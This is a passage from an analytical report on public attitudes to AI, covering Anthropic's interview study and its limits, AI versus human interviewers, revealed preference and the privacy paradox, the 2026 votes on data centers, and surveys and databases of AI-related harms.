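Counting the whole interview doesn't always give a higher figure. The table's figure for job displacement is 18%, lower than the 22.3% for jobs and the economy, because that category also includes inequality and wages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reanalysed the same interviews and put worry about displacement at a fifth.

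### How far to trust the results

The interviews covered only people who already used Claude and agreed to take part. People who avoid chatbots to protect their privacy were probably almost entirely absent, which may help explain why surveillance and privacy ranked only seventh. Kirchner, in *AI Use*, an article for the German technology site heise, sees this bias in the balance of benefits over harms, but adds that users at least know what they are talking about. Users also encounter more AI mistakes than non-users, so the public would probably report fewer. Nearly half the respondents lived in North America or Western Europe, so the overall percentages reflect those regions more than the list of 159 countries might suggest.

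Asking about hopes first may also have affected the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have made people dwell on the positive side and on conflicts between benefits and harms, and that some may have put less effort into later answers. It argues that this can't explain everything. If question order had created the link between hopes and fears, the link should be about equally strong for all five pairs of benefits and harms, but people who raised a benefit were 1.6 to 3 times as likely to raise the matching harm, depending on the pair. Anthropic also expected enthusiasts to defend what they wanted from AI, yet those who wanted emotional support worried more about dependence than about being denied it.

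This is a reasonable defence of the link, but it doesn't show that the overall level of concern is accurate. If people tired or became more positive as the interview went on, they could have mentioned fewer worries of every kind while the differences between pairs remained.

Anthropic was also studying its own customers. It wrote the questions, built the interviewer and the classifiers, and chose which quotations to publish. According to its privacy page for the interviews, it uses the answers for research and to improve its models and services. The interviewer told the developer that it came from Anthropic and praised the developer's answers, calling one "beautifully articulated". Some people may soften criticism of a company in those circumstances. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, another study of a system by the people who built it, openly acknowledges that this limited how much criticism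 could come out.

Even so, the published results include many that a chatbot company would not welcome. Unreliability was the top concern, and Anthropic quotes a South Korean user who confided in Claude instead of a friend and lost the friendship.

Classifier error is harder to judge because the main article gives no error rate and leaves details of the method to an appendix. Results from other tasks suggest that accuracy varies a good deal with the material. A sentiment classifier that Anthropic tested for another study correctly labelled 92.4% of film reviews as positive or negative, but only 67.6% of tweets, which it could also label neutral.

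As with careless survey answers, classification errors matter most for rare concerns. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the people who voice a concern and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If 25% of people voiced it, the classifier would flag 0.90 × 25 + 0.05 × 75 = 26.3%, which is close. If 2% voiced it, the classifier would flag 0.90 × 2 + 0.05 × 98 = 6.7%, which is more than three times the true share and matches the published figure for existential risk. These error rates are hypothetical, and the real ones may be much lower, but the figures for the most common concerns are clearly more reliable than those for the rarest. The order of jobs and autonomy is also uncertain, because they are only 0.4 points apart.

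Anthropic also cautions that respondents in the reanalysis often weren't asked about their occupation or career stage, so Claude inferred these from passing remarks and could be wrong.

### AI interviewers and human interviewers

Anthropic's results also depend on whether a chatbot can interview people well. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI interview?* by randomly assigning 41 university students to an AI interviewer or to one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers. All the interviews were conducted by text chat and covered asking for help with academic work. The students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a human.

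The median interview lasted about 28 minutes with a human and 29 with the AI interviewer. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce each question, compared with 39 for the humans, so it asked an average of 31 questions while the humans asked 14. Students wrote 65% more text in total for the AI interviewer. Their individual answers to it were shorter, at 112 characters compared with 150, but with so few students this difference could be due to chance.

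Two coders used unlabeled transcripts to rate how specific and relevant the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Relevance averaged 4.9 for both kinds of interviewer. Specificity averaged 3.8 for the humans and 3.6 for the AI system, and the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer skipped a total of 22 questions, while no student with a human interviewer skipped any. Skipping may feel less rude with a machine, or students may have tired of its many follow-up questions.

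The AI interviewer was a small open model, far weaker than current commercial ones, and it malfunctioned so badly on the first day that the researchers discarded four interviews. A stronger model might do better, and so might human interviewers who could meet people face to face, where it is easier to build trust.

Geiecke and Jaravel had stronger models conduct interviews and asked trained sociologists to grade the transcripts. The sociologists judged the AI interviews comparable to what an average human expert could achieve by text chat. In a further comparison, the AI interviews came close to interviews that sociologists had conducted. Respondents to the AI interviewer wrote 142% more words than people who answered in ordinary text boxes. In interviews before the 2024 French election, some people preferred the AI interviewer because they felt it didn't judge them.

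Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to interviews conducted by AI, by voice, by text or by whichever of the two they preferred, but could analyse only 571. They couldn't match about a quarter of respondents to their survey records, and others dropped out, especially those who had to use voice. Respondents who finished rated the interview at least as highly as the standard survey on most points, yet many said they would prefer the standard survey next time.

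Answers by text chat also became shorter after about the tenth exchange. In the developer's transcript, the question about concerns was the interviewer's eighth message, so tiredness may have affected answers to the follow-up questions more than the first answer. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with instructions written for an older model, the interviewer lost focus and asked too many questions, and they went back to the older model.

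*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that AI voice interviewers already outperform automated telephone menus but make transcription errors, detect emotion poorly and ask follow-up questions of uneven quality. Three of the researchers work for the interviewing company VKL Research.

None of these comparisons tested whether people describe worries about AI differently when they are talking to an AI system. They might be more candid because a machine doesn't judge them, or more polite because it is the thing they are criticising.

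### Smaller studies, focus groups and panels

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) collected fears and hopes from 330 Americans through an interactive website. The participants came from Prolific and matched the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The website then showed them which influential figures in AI had views closest to theirs. The researchers took those figures from a 2023 *Time* list of 100 people and coded their views from the magazine's interviews.

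The public participants feared that AI would get out of control and saw few benefits, while the influential figures saw many benefits and emphasised regulation. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on regulation deflects attention from making money, but the interviews can't show whether that was the motive. The two groups also spoke in very different settings, since the influential figures were talking to journalists on the record.

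The public's fear of losing control seems at odds with Anthropic's results, in which existential risk came last. Part of the difference is probably due to how each study defined its categories. Anthropic counted worries about AI making decisions without oversight in its autonomy category, which came third, but other researchers might reasonably have counted them as fear of losing control.

Before the large study, Anthropic (2025) tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork websites: 1,000 from a general range of occupations, 125 creative workers and 125 scientists. In the general group, 86% said that AI saved them time, and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future. That share is far higher than the 22% who raised jobs and the economy in the large study, probably because even an open interview steers people towards its subject, which here was work.

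In the interviews, 69% of the general group mentioned stigma around using AI. One fact-checker kept quiet about using it because colleagues disliked it. Very few non-users in Pew's survey gave fear of being judged as a major reason for avoiding chatbots, so working people who do use AI may face this problem more. Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews with scientists, which fits the larger study, where unreliability ranked first.

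People can still misdescribe their own behaviour in interviews. Of the professionals, 65% said that AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. When Anthropic analysed actual Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The conversations came from different people, and users may rework an answer after the chat ends, but professionals may also see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is.

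In a focus group, a researcher leads a discussion among a handful of people. They can prompt, challenge or embarrass one another, so focus groups are good for learning how people talk about a subject but poor for estimating what percentage hold a view. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) mentions dozens of in-person focus groups about AI but gives no results from them. Moreira and colleagues cite other researchers who held online focus groups on how patients should take part in developing medical AI, and discussions with film and television makers on how the media influence beliefs about AI.

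Citizens' panels and similar deliberations have people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. In one project, participants used a system called Polis to suggest rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on one another's suggestions. Taiwan used an online platform for a national discussion of policy on deepfakes. The aim is to find out what people would want after thinking a question through, so the results are a poor measure of how worried the wider public is now.

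### Prompted and unprompted rankings

Jobs and misinformation rank fairly high among people's concerns about AI, whether they pick from a list or answer freely. In Anthropic's open interviews, jobs came second and misinformation sixth. Among AI researchers who wrote down their biggest worry for O'Donovan and colleagues, misinformation came third and jobs fourth. On Travis M.'s list of 16 concerns, misinformation came first and jobs fourth, and on the Public Record's list of 20, jobs came first and misinformation third.

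People report more concerns when given a list than when asked an open question. Respondents in Anthropic's open interviews raised 2.3 concerns on average, while the Public Record's respondents flagged about six or more. Travis M.'s respondents rated each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), and 15 of the 16 concerns averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The exception was the concern that AI systems might suffer. People who rated one concern highly tended to rate the others highly too, and a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. Many ratings on a list therefore seem to reflect overall unease about AI as much as a view about the particular danger.

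People also give high ratings to dangers they seldom bring up. Scams and manipulation ranked second on Travis M.'s list and authoritarian control third, but in Anthropic's open interviews malicious use ranked eighth and surveillance seventh. Unreliability and loss of thinking skills, which users experience directly, ranked first and fourth in the interviews. The type of question may not explain the whole difference, since Travis M. surveyed Americans and Anthropic interviewed Claude users around the world.

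Researchers can follow open-ended interviews with a standard survey. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed Americans about the effects they expected from the new Trump administration's policies, then confirmed in a standard survey of other people that those expectations were relevant. Anthropic says researchers should similarly confirm its findings on work with surveys that ask about the topics directly.

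## Concern compared with what people do

Americans have taken up chatbots quickly without becoming more positive about AI. The share of adults who use a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew figures reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) notes that the 2024 survey asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot, while the 2026 survey asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new one, so the real growth may be larger.

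Opinion of AI didn't improve over the same period. Pew's overall figure for concern barely moved, and concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points, although 66% of them use chatbots, the highest share of any age group. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar pattern in three waves of an opt-in survey. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of US adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest hardly changed, ending at 46%.

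### What a choice can reveal

Economists often judge what people want by what they choose rather than what they say, an approach they call revealed preference. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, applies this idea to AI. He argues that people tell pollsters they dislike it but keep using it, so their behaviour shows what they really think. The argument has some force, because complaining to a pollster takes little effort, whereas people who open a chatbot every day spend time on it, and sometimes money.

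A choice shows a preference only if the person could have chosen otherwise, understood the options and was deciding the same thing the pollster asked about. Many uses of AI fail at least one of these conditions.

Some people use AI because their employer requires it. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job requires it. If everyone in the second group does use it, about seven in ten people who use AI at work are required to. Employer requirements can't account for most of the growth, though, because personal use rose from 45% to 68% of adults, nearly twice the rise in use at work.

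Defaults such as AI search summaries matter more outside work, and 70% of UK adults told King's College London they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) distinguish choosing to use AI from being exposed to it passively, as benefit claimants are when software assesses them. Passive exposure can't show what people prefer, and many object to it. Fewer than one in ten respondents to the Rutgers survey would let AI decide alone whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. Someone can consistently use a chatbot to write a job application and not want a machine to reject it.

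People can also benefit from a product and still expect it to harm society. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, three in ten US adults (about six in ten chatbot users) said chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, describe Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker in Virginia who regularly uses AI to find health care resources for elderly patients. He believes it could soon replace him and has been asking chatbots how to save for retirement. His behaviour shows that he finds chatbots useful, but it doesn't show that he is glad they exist.

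### Why one person's abstention changes little

Segal would also gain nothing by giving up AI, because his employer could still replace him with it. The same is true of any harm caused by everyone's combined use.

Suppose that 100 million people each gain $200 a year in convenience from using a chatbot. Suppose also that each person's use does $300 of damage, perhaps by filling the internet with unreliable text, and that this damage falls equally on all 100 million. The damage that one person's use does to that same person is $300 / 100,000,000, or three ten-thousandths of a cent. These are one person's gains and losses, to the nearest dollar:

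| | Everyone else uses the chatbot | Nobody else uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This person uses it | $200 − $300 = −$100 | +$200 |
| This person abstains | −$300 | $0 |

Each person is $200 better off using the chatbot than abstaining, whatever the others do. So everyone uses it, and everyone ends up $100 worse off than if nobody did. If a pollster asked these people whether chatbots do more harm than good, they could correctly answer "more harm" even though they all use one.

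Now suppose that each person's use does only $100 of damage. Everyone still uses the chatbot, but they all end up $100 better off. Usage is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from usage figures whether the worry is justified.

People caught in the harmful version can escape it only by acting together. In May 2026, Euronews (2026) mentioned QuitGPT as one of several anti-AI movements that were starting to form. But unlike a law, a boycott would let each member gain $200 by quietly dropping out.

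### The privacy paradox

Long before ChatGPT, researchers were arguing about the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) reviews the studies. In one from 2000, people shopped online with the help of an animated chatbot, which asked many personal questions that had little to do with the purchase. The shoppers had signed an agreement that allowed the sale of their data to an anonymous buyer. Most still disclosed enough for the researchers to build a fairly revealing profile, including many who had said they cared about privacy. In 2007 another group named this pattern the privacy paradox.

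In a German experiment, participants bought a DVD from one of two otherwise identical online stores. One store was a euro cheaper but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper store, although 75% had reported a very strong interest in data protection.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which thousands of MIT students were offered a digital wallet, an app for holding digital currency. Students who said they cared about privacy readily gave up private data for convenience or a small incentive, and small incentives sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Reassuring but irrelevant information had a similar effect. The researchers also listed the featured wallets in random order,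 and the order influenced which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Telling students more about the privacy trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to what they had said they wanted.

These results support Andreessen's argument less than they first seem to. The wallets were listed in a random order, unrelated to what the students wanted, yet that order changed what they chose. If a wallet's place in a list can do that, many people will surely use a chatbot preinstalled on their phone, or a summary placed above their search results, without particularly wanting it.

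Solove argues that there is no paradox, because attitudes and behaviour are not rival measures of the same thing. In his view, a person who hands over a date of birth is making a decision about the risk of sharing particular data in a particular setting, while a person who tells a pollster that privacy matters is expressing a general value. He thinks both sides of the debate miss this distinction. Some commentators take behaviour as the true measure of how much people value privacy, and often conclude that governments should regulate privacy less. Others argue that bias, manipulation and ignorance distort people's behaviour. Solove also considers it rational for people to give up trying to manage their data, because nobody can work out what thousands of organisations will do with it over the years.

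His reply works less well when the attitude and the behaviour concern the same practice. In a study of Gmail that he cites, people rated automated scanning of their email at 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% would pay for a service without scanning, and the median amount among those people was $15 a year. People seem to dislike scanning strongly but would pay little to avoid it. Some may refuse to pay because they think an email provider shouldn't scan their messages in the first place, just as someone might refuse to pay a neighbour to stop playing loud music.

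Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, offers another explanation. He concludes from an online field experiment that people seem inconsistent because they are uncertain about the risks. Chatbot users are in much the same position, since they can't easily find out what a company might do with a conversation years later.

### Why heavy users worry less

In the Public Record, the large opt-in survey of Americans from late 2025, people who used AI often were less worried about it than people who didn't. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who never used it there. Worry about cognitive dependency was 46% among daily users at work and 62% among people who never used it there. The 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives were less worried than the public about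 all 20 harms on the survey's list.

Heavy users of AI may worry less about it because experience reassures them. Anthropic suggests that regular users may learn to work alongside AI or see its limits at first hand. Another possibility is that the people who take up AI were never very worried about it. Almost two-thirds of the heaviest users described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic thinks this difference probably explains why they worry less. Heavy users may also underrate how much they have come to rely on AI.

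A British survey found the same gap and has the same limitation. Gilbert and Zandermann report that 26% of people who used AI weekly saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Weekly users were still more likely to see AI as an opportunity after a statistical adjustment for demographics, but that adjustment can't account for whether people already liked the idea of AI before they used it. Gilbert and Zandermann conclude that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

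Other evidence counts against the idea that contact with AI is generally reassuring. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 American workers in February 2026, reported by O'Brien and Sanders, 18% thought new technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years. Among those whose employer had adopted AI, the figure was 23%. About four in ten workers were in that group, so the figure for the rest was about 15%. Workers rarely choose an employer for its AI policy, so enthusiasm for AI is less likely to distort this comparison. However, the firms that adopt AI may be those whose jobs it can most easily do. In the Public Record, too, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job losses than people with a high school education or less, although the heaviest users of AI tend to be college graduates.

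In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, nearly the same as the 50% of all adults. The question was about AI in general, so daily users may share the general worry but be less worried about their own prospects.

Experience with AI could still be reassuring even though use has spread and concern hasn't fallen, because the effect on overall concern would be small. In the Public Record, daily users are 16 points less likely to worry than non-users. About 16% of adults have become users since 2024. Even if taking up a chatbot made each of them the full 16 points less likely to worry, overall concern would have fallen by only 0.16 × 16 = 2.6 points, and a few weeks of alarming news could easily hide a drop that small.

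Researchers could separate these explanations with a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. Worry should fall after people start using AI if experience reassures them, but should already be low beforehand if less worried people are simply more likely to start. The Annenberg surveys go back to largely the same Americans, so similar surveys could test this if they also recorded use. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give free access and training to a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users, then compare the two halves' worries some months later. To test whether heavy users underrate their reliance, researchers could ask them to predict how they would manage without AI, then pay a random selection of them to go without it for two weeks and compare their work with their predictions.

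### Who would miss AI

The Public Record contains a rough check on reliance, in which Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About one in five of the 56% who worried about dependence expected significant disruption, compared with about one in three of those who didn't worry. These figures imply that roughly a quarter of Americans expect significant disruption, and that more than half of them aren't worried about dependence.

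Anthropic concludes that dependence is so far mostly a fear about the future. The figures fit that conclusion, but they also fit the possibility that worried people have avoided becoming dependent by using AI less. Disruption is also a loose measure of the dependence people fear. An accountant might be badly disrupted by losing a spreadsheet but still be able to do the arithmetic, and a student who no longer writes essays unaided might not expect any disruption from losing AI during the holidays.

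A Rutgers survey asked respondents whether they understood the basics of how AI works, then had them judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Of all adults, 59% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 48%. Among daily users, 82% said so, but their average score was 49%. Guessing every answer would give an average of 50%, so the statements must have been hard or included some common misconceptions.

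Daily users are therefore much more confident than other people but don't know noticeably more, at least on this test. If they worry less, greater knowledge of the technology is probably not the reason. They could still be right about some things, because people can judge whether a chatbot helps them write a letter without knowing how it works.

### Cutting back

Avoiding AI reveals people's preferences as much as using it does. King's College London found in June 2026 that 42% of UK adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, including some who feel positive about it. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for their usual way of working (22%). The second reason is closer to habit than to worry, so limiting AI use is not always a sign of concern.

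*AI* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same survey of 2,055 people, reports that members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older people to use AI regularly and also more likely to limit their use. Both can be true because only people who use a product can cut down on it. A lack of skill doesn't explain the avoidance, since members of Generation Z were overwhelmingly confident that they could use AI. The survey relied on people's own accounts, though, and someone who has cut down from fifty questions a day to forty could truthfully say they were limiting their use.

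American workers gave Gallup similar reasons for not using AI. About half use it at work once a year or less. Among workers who have AI tools available and don't use them, 46% said they prefer to keep working as they do now. About four in ten were ethically opposed to AI, and similar shares were concerned about data privacy or didn't believe AI could help with their work. People could evidently give several reasons, so the poll doesn't show how many would start using AI if their privacy concerns alone were resolved.

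Among Americans who told Gottfried and colleagues that they didn't use chatbots, about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start in the next 12 months, and 21% thought they were at least somewhat likely to.

### What voters did in November 2026

Voting lets people act on a concern without first giving up the product. In the American elections of 3 November 2026, some voters could decide directly on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Lundry (2026), a pollster who built a website to track the local measures, reports in *Data Center Doldrums* that the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of 47. Its median share of the vote was about 77%. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a slightly smaller count two days after the election.

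In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had collected signatures to overturn four decisions that would have let a developer build on about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters chose to overturn all four decisions. The one measure that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Its wording didn't mention data centers, and restrictions that mentioned them won more support on average (76%) than those that didn't (64%).

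Only about 260,000 people in ten states voted on these measures, and opponents of data centers had often gotten them onto the ballot. But opposition extends beyond those places. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that it rose from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61% in the summer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which large majorities of voters across the country opposed having a data center built in their community.

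These votes are weaker evidence of what people think about AI itself. Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election, in which data centers were the part of the cost of living that voters could see. Voters who reject a local data center can also keep using their chatbot, which will run on computers somewhere else. Like the users in the example with the $200 gain, they can keep the benefit and refuse a share of the cost, so a landslide against data centers is compatible with growing use of AI.

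AI seems to have moved few votes between candidates. In the CBS exit polls, data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten the state of democracy. These results are compatible because voters can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed data centers but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI didn't decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. One reason may be that supporters of both parties want similar AI policies. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict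 regulation of AI.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so the spending is decent evidence that they expected these advertisements to work, though not that the advertisements won votes. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and its count includes advertisements that attacked billionaire donors or tax breaks rather than AI.

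The AI industry's election spending had no obvious success either. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. (A super PAC is a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates.) But Republicans lost heavily across the country, including in states where they usually win, so many of these candidates would probably have lost even without the industry's support.

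Primary elections remove the effect of party because all the candidates belong to the same one. In a Democratic primary in New York in June, the super PAC Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who supports AI safety legislation, and he narrowly lost. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who argued that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and nobody can know how Bores would have done without the attacks. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill and supports a pause in building data centers, so his win is not good evidence that voters wanted lighter regulation.

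## Harms people report and harms on record

Survey researchers can ask people directly whether AI has harmed them, which a vote against a data center doesn't show. Volunteers and international bodies collect news reports of AI going wrong, and a few companies publish figures on problems among their users. This evidence covers things that have already happened, so it is closer to social outcomes than worry is, but none of it measures how a whole population has changed.

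### What two-thirds of the UK public have met online

In a late 2024 survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people about their experiences of four kinds of online harm "that may have been AI-generated": false information, financial fraud or scams, deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos), and content that promotes violence, abuse or hate. Two-thirds (67%) had encountered at least one of these a few times or more, and 39% had encountered one many times. False information was the most common at 61%, followed by financial fraud and deepfakes at 58% each and violent or hateful content at 39%.

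Since 61% had encountered false information, at least nine in ten of the people in the 67% must have done so. Most of the people in the headline figure have therefore come across something untrue online, which is hard to avoid.

The figure also depends on what people understand by experiencing a harm. Someone who reports experiencing financial fraud may have lost their savings or only deleted a suspicious text message. Someone who reports experiencing a deepfake may have laughed at a fake video of a politician or found a fake nude picture of themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses "experienced", "encountered" and "exposure" to describe the results, and it doesn't separate victims from onlookers.

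The wider meaning has a precedent in the Alan Turing Institute's *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions* (2023), which asked more than four thousand people how far they had "experienced content" they considered harmful. People usually experience content by seeing it. The 2024 results reached the press without the cautious "may have been". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) refers to people who "encountered some form of AI-related harm", and Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* says most of the public have "experienced an AI-related harm".

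Another UK survey suggests how much the wording matters. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15.8% of respondents had been exposed to harmful deepfakes, whereas 58% told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that they had come across deepfakes. Many people had probably seen a deepfake without considering it harmful. This is a likelier explanation than the spread of deepfakes during 2024, because exposure would have had to more than triple within months to account for the gap. Concern was nearly the same in both surveys, with 90.4% concerned about deepfakes in *Behind the Deepfake* and 94% concerned about the spread of harmful AI-generated content in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey.

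Younger people reported more of some harms. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 85% had encountered deepfakes and 81% false information. Only 73 people in this group took part, so these figures have margins of error of 8 or 9 points even before allowing for weighting. Among people aged 65 to 74, the most common harms were fraud (57%) and false information (53%). Men reported more harm than women, but this may not mean the internet is safer for women. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that some women post fewer photos and opinions because they fear becoming targets. Such caution would reduce the number of harms they report, and the figures would leave out this effect of online harm.

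### Whether people can tell that AI was involved

For each of the four harms, at least 20% of respondents weren't sure whether AI had played a part, and the others may have been overconfident. Which?, a British consumer organisation, showed 514 UK adults three videos each, chosen at random from two deepfakes and two real recordings, and 70% failed to identify all three correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each video would fail 87.5% of the time. If people judged each video independently and the videos were equally difficult, a 30% success rate means they were right about two times in three.

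Asking people how often AI has fooled them doesn't solve the problem. In a survey covered in Public First's *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased*, 68% of respondents said they had mistaken AI-generated content for something else. They could only report the mistakes they later discovered, so the true share is probably higher. (Public First did the work for Tools for Humanity, which sells technology for proving that an internet user is human and so benefits from worry about fakes.)

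People who have read a lot about AI scams may also blame AI for a message that someone typed by hand. A more informative survey would ask separately whether people had seen a scam, whether they had lost money to it, and what made them think AI was involved. Even then, it couldn't show how many of the victims would have lost money to an ordinary scam instead.

### How an event reaches a database

An incident database is a public list of reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that contributors submit news reports, volunteer editors review them, and reports about the same event are grouped into a single incident. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports, about five per incident.

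In one of those incidents, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A case like this enters the database only if a victim notices the loss and is not too embarrassed to tell anyone, somebody works out that the video was fake, a journalist writes about it, a contributor finds the article, and an editor accepts it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor's software scans the news, groups articles about the same event and classifies the events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't. Because the monitor doesn't rely on volunteers to submit events, it covers far more of them than the AI Incident Database, but software also makes the judgments that editors make there.

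The totals depend heavily on the counting method. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. AI News reports that the OECD's monitor reached a peak of 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts the monitor's recent monthly average above 300. At that pace it would record more than 3,600 events in a year, about ten times the AI Incident Database's 2025 total. So neither total measures how many times AI has done harm.

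The AI Incident Database also counts each entry as one, however much harm it involved. One entry is a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll, after 11 rows of men. Another is Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. The annual count can therefore rise even when the total harm falls.

### Why the count rises

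The number of recorded incidents grew by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Three quantities multiplied together determine the count:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that reach the database

Any one of the three could have produced the whole increase. So could a combination, such as 25% more use, 10% more harm per use and a 13% rise in the share of harms that reach the database, since 1.25 × 1.10 × 1.13 ≈ 1.55. The count alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

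Growth in use is the easiest of the three factors to check. The share of US adults who use chatbots grew by 48% between 2024 and February 2026. If use of AI in general grew at the same rate, the other two factors would together account for a rise of only about 5% (1.55 / 1.48 = 1.05). The comparison is rough, because the database covers the whole world and many systems besides chatbots, and existing users may also have started using AI more often. Still, the count could rise by half without AI becoming noticeably more dangerous to each user. Society would still have more harm to deal with, because more use at the same level of risk produces more victims.

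Changes in reporting are harder to measure and could push the count in either direction. Journalists now look for AI stories and are probably quicker to mention AI when software goes wrong. Booth (2026), in the *Time* article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports a steady rise in incidents such as deepfake scams and delusions that chatbots encouraged. But as a harm becomes common, journalists may report a smaller share of cases, and the count could level off while the harm is still growing. For example, the first company to lose money to a deepfake of its boss made headlines around the world, but later cases may not be reported at all.

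Counts for recent years are also incomplete. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the database's editors keep revising the counts for past years as well as the current one. Figures for the same year may therefore differ depending on when they were published, so it is safer to compare two years using figures published on the same day.

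The databases are more useful as collections of cases than as measures of how common harms are. They show what kinds of harm have occurred, to whom and through which products, and a regulator can learn a good deal from that. They include only a tiny part of what people report. If 58% of UK adults have encountered financial fraud that may have involved AI, that is roughly 30 million people, though many of them lost nothing. The AI Incident Database has about 130 incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 15% of its total, from the whole world and all years up to January 2025.

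### Risks that experts name and harms that reach the news

Rao and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with two lists of AI risks. The first came from "model cards", the pages that developers often write to describe the AI models they share on the website Hugging Face. The researchers collected 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. About 96% of those sections were exact copies of others, and 85% had no real information about risk, mostly because the developer had not filled in the template. The rest mentioned risks 37,401 times, counting repeats. The second list was the MIT Risk Repository, which contains 967 risks from 43 frameworks by researchers and companies.

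The researchers then sorted the developers' risks and the recorded incidents into the repository's seven categories using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Two of the categories, discrimination and toxicity (27%) and system failures (24%), cover about half the recorded harms. These are the figures for the other five:

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
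| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
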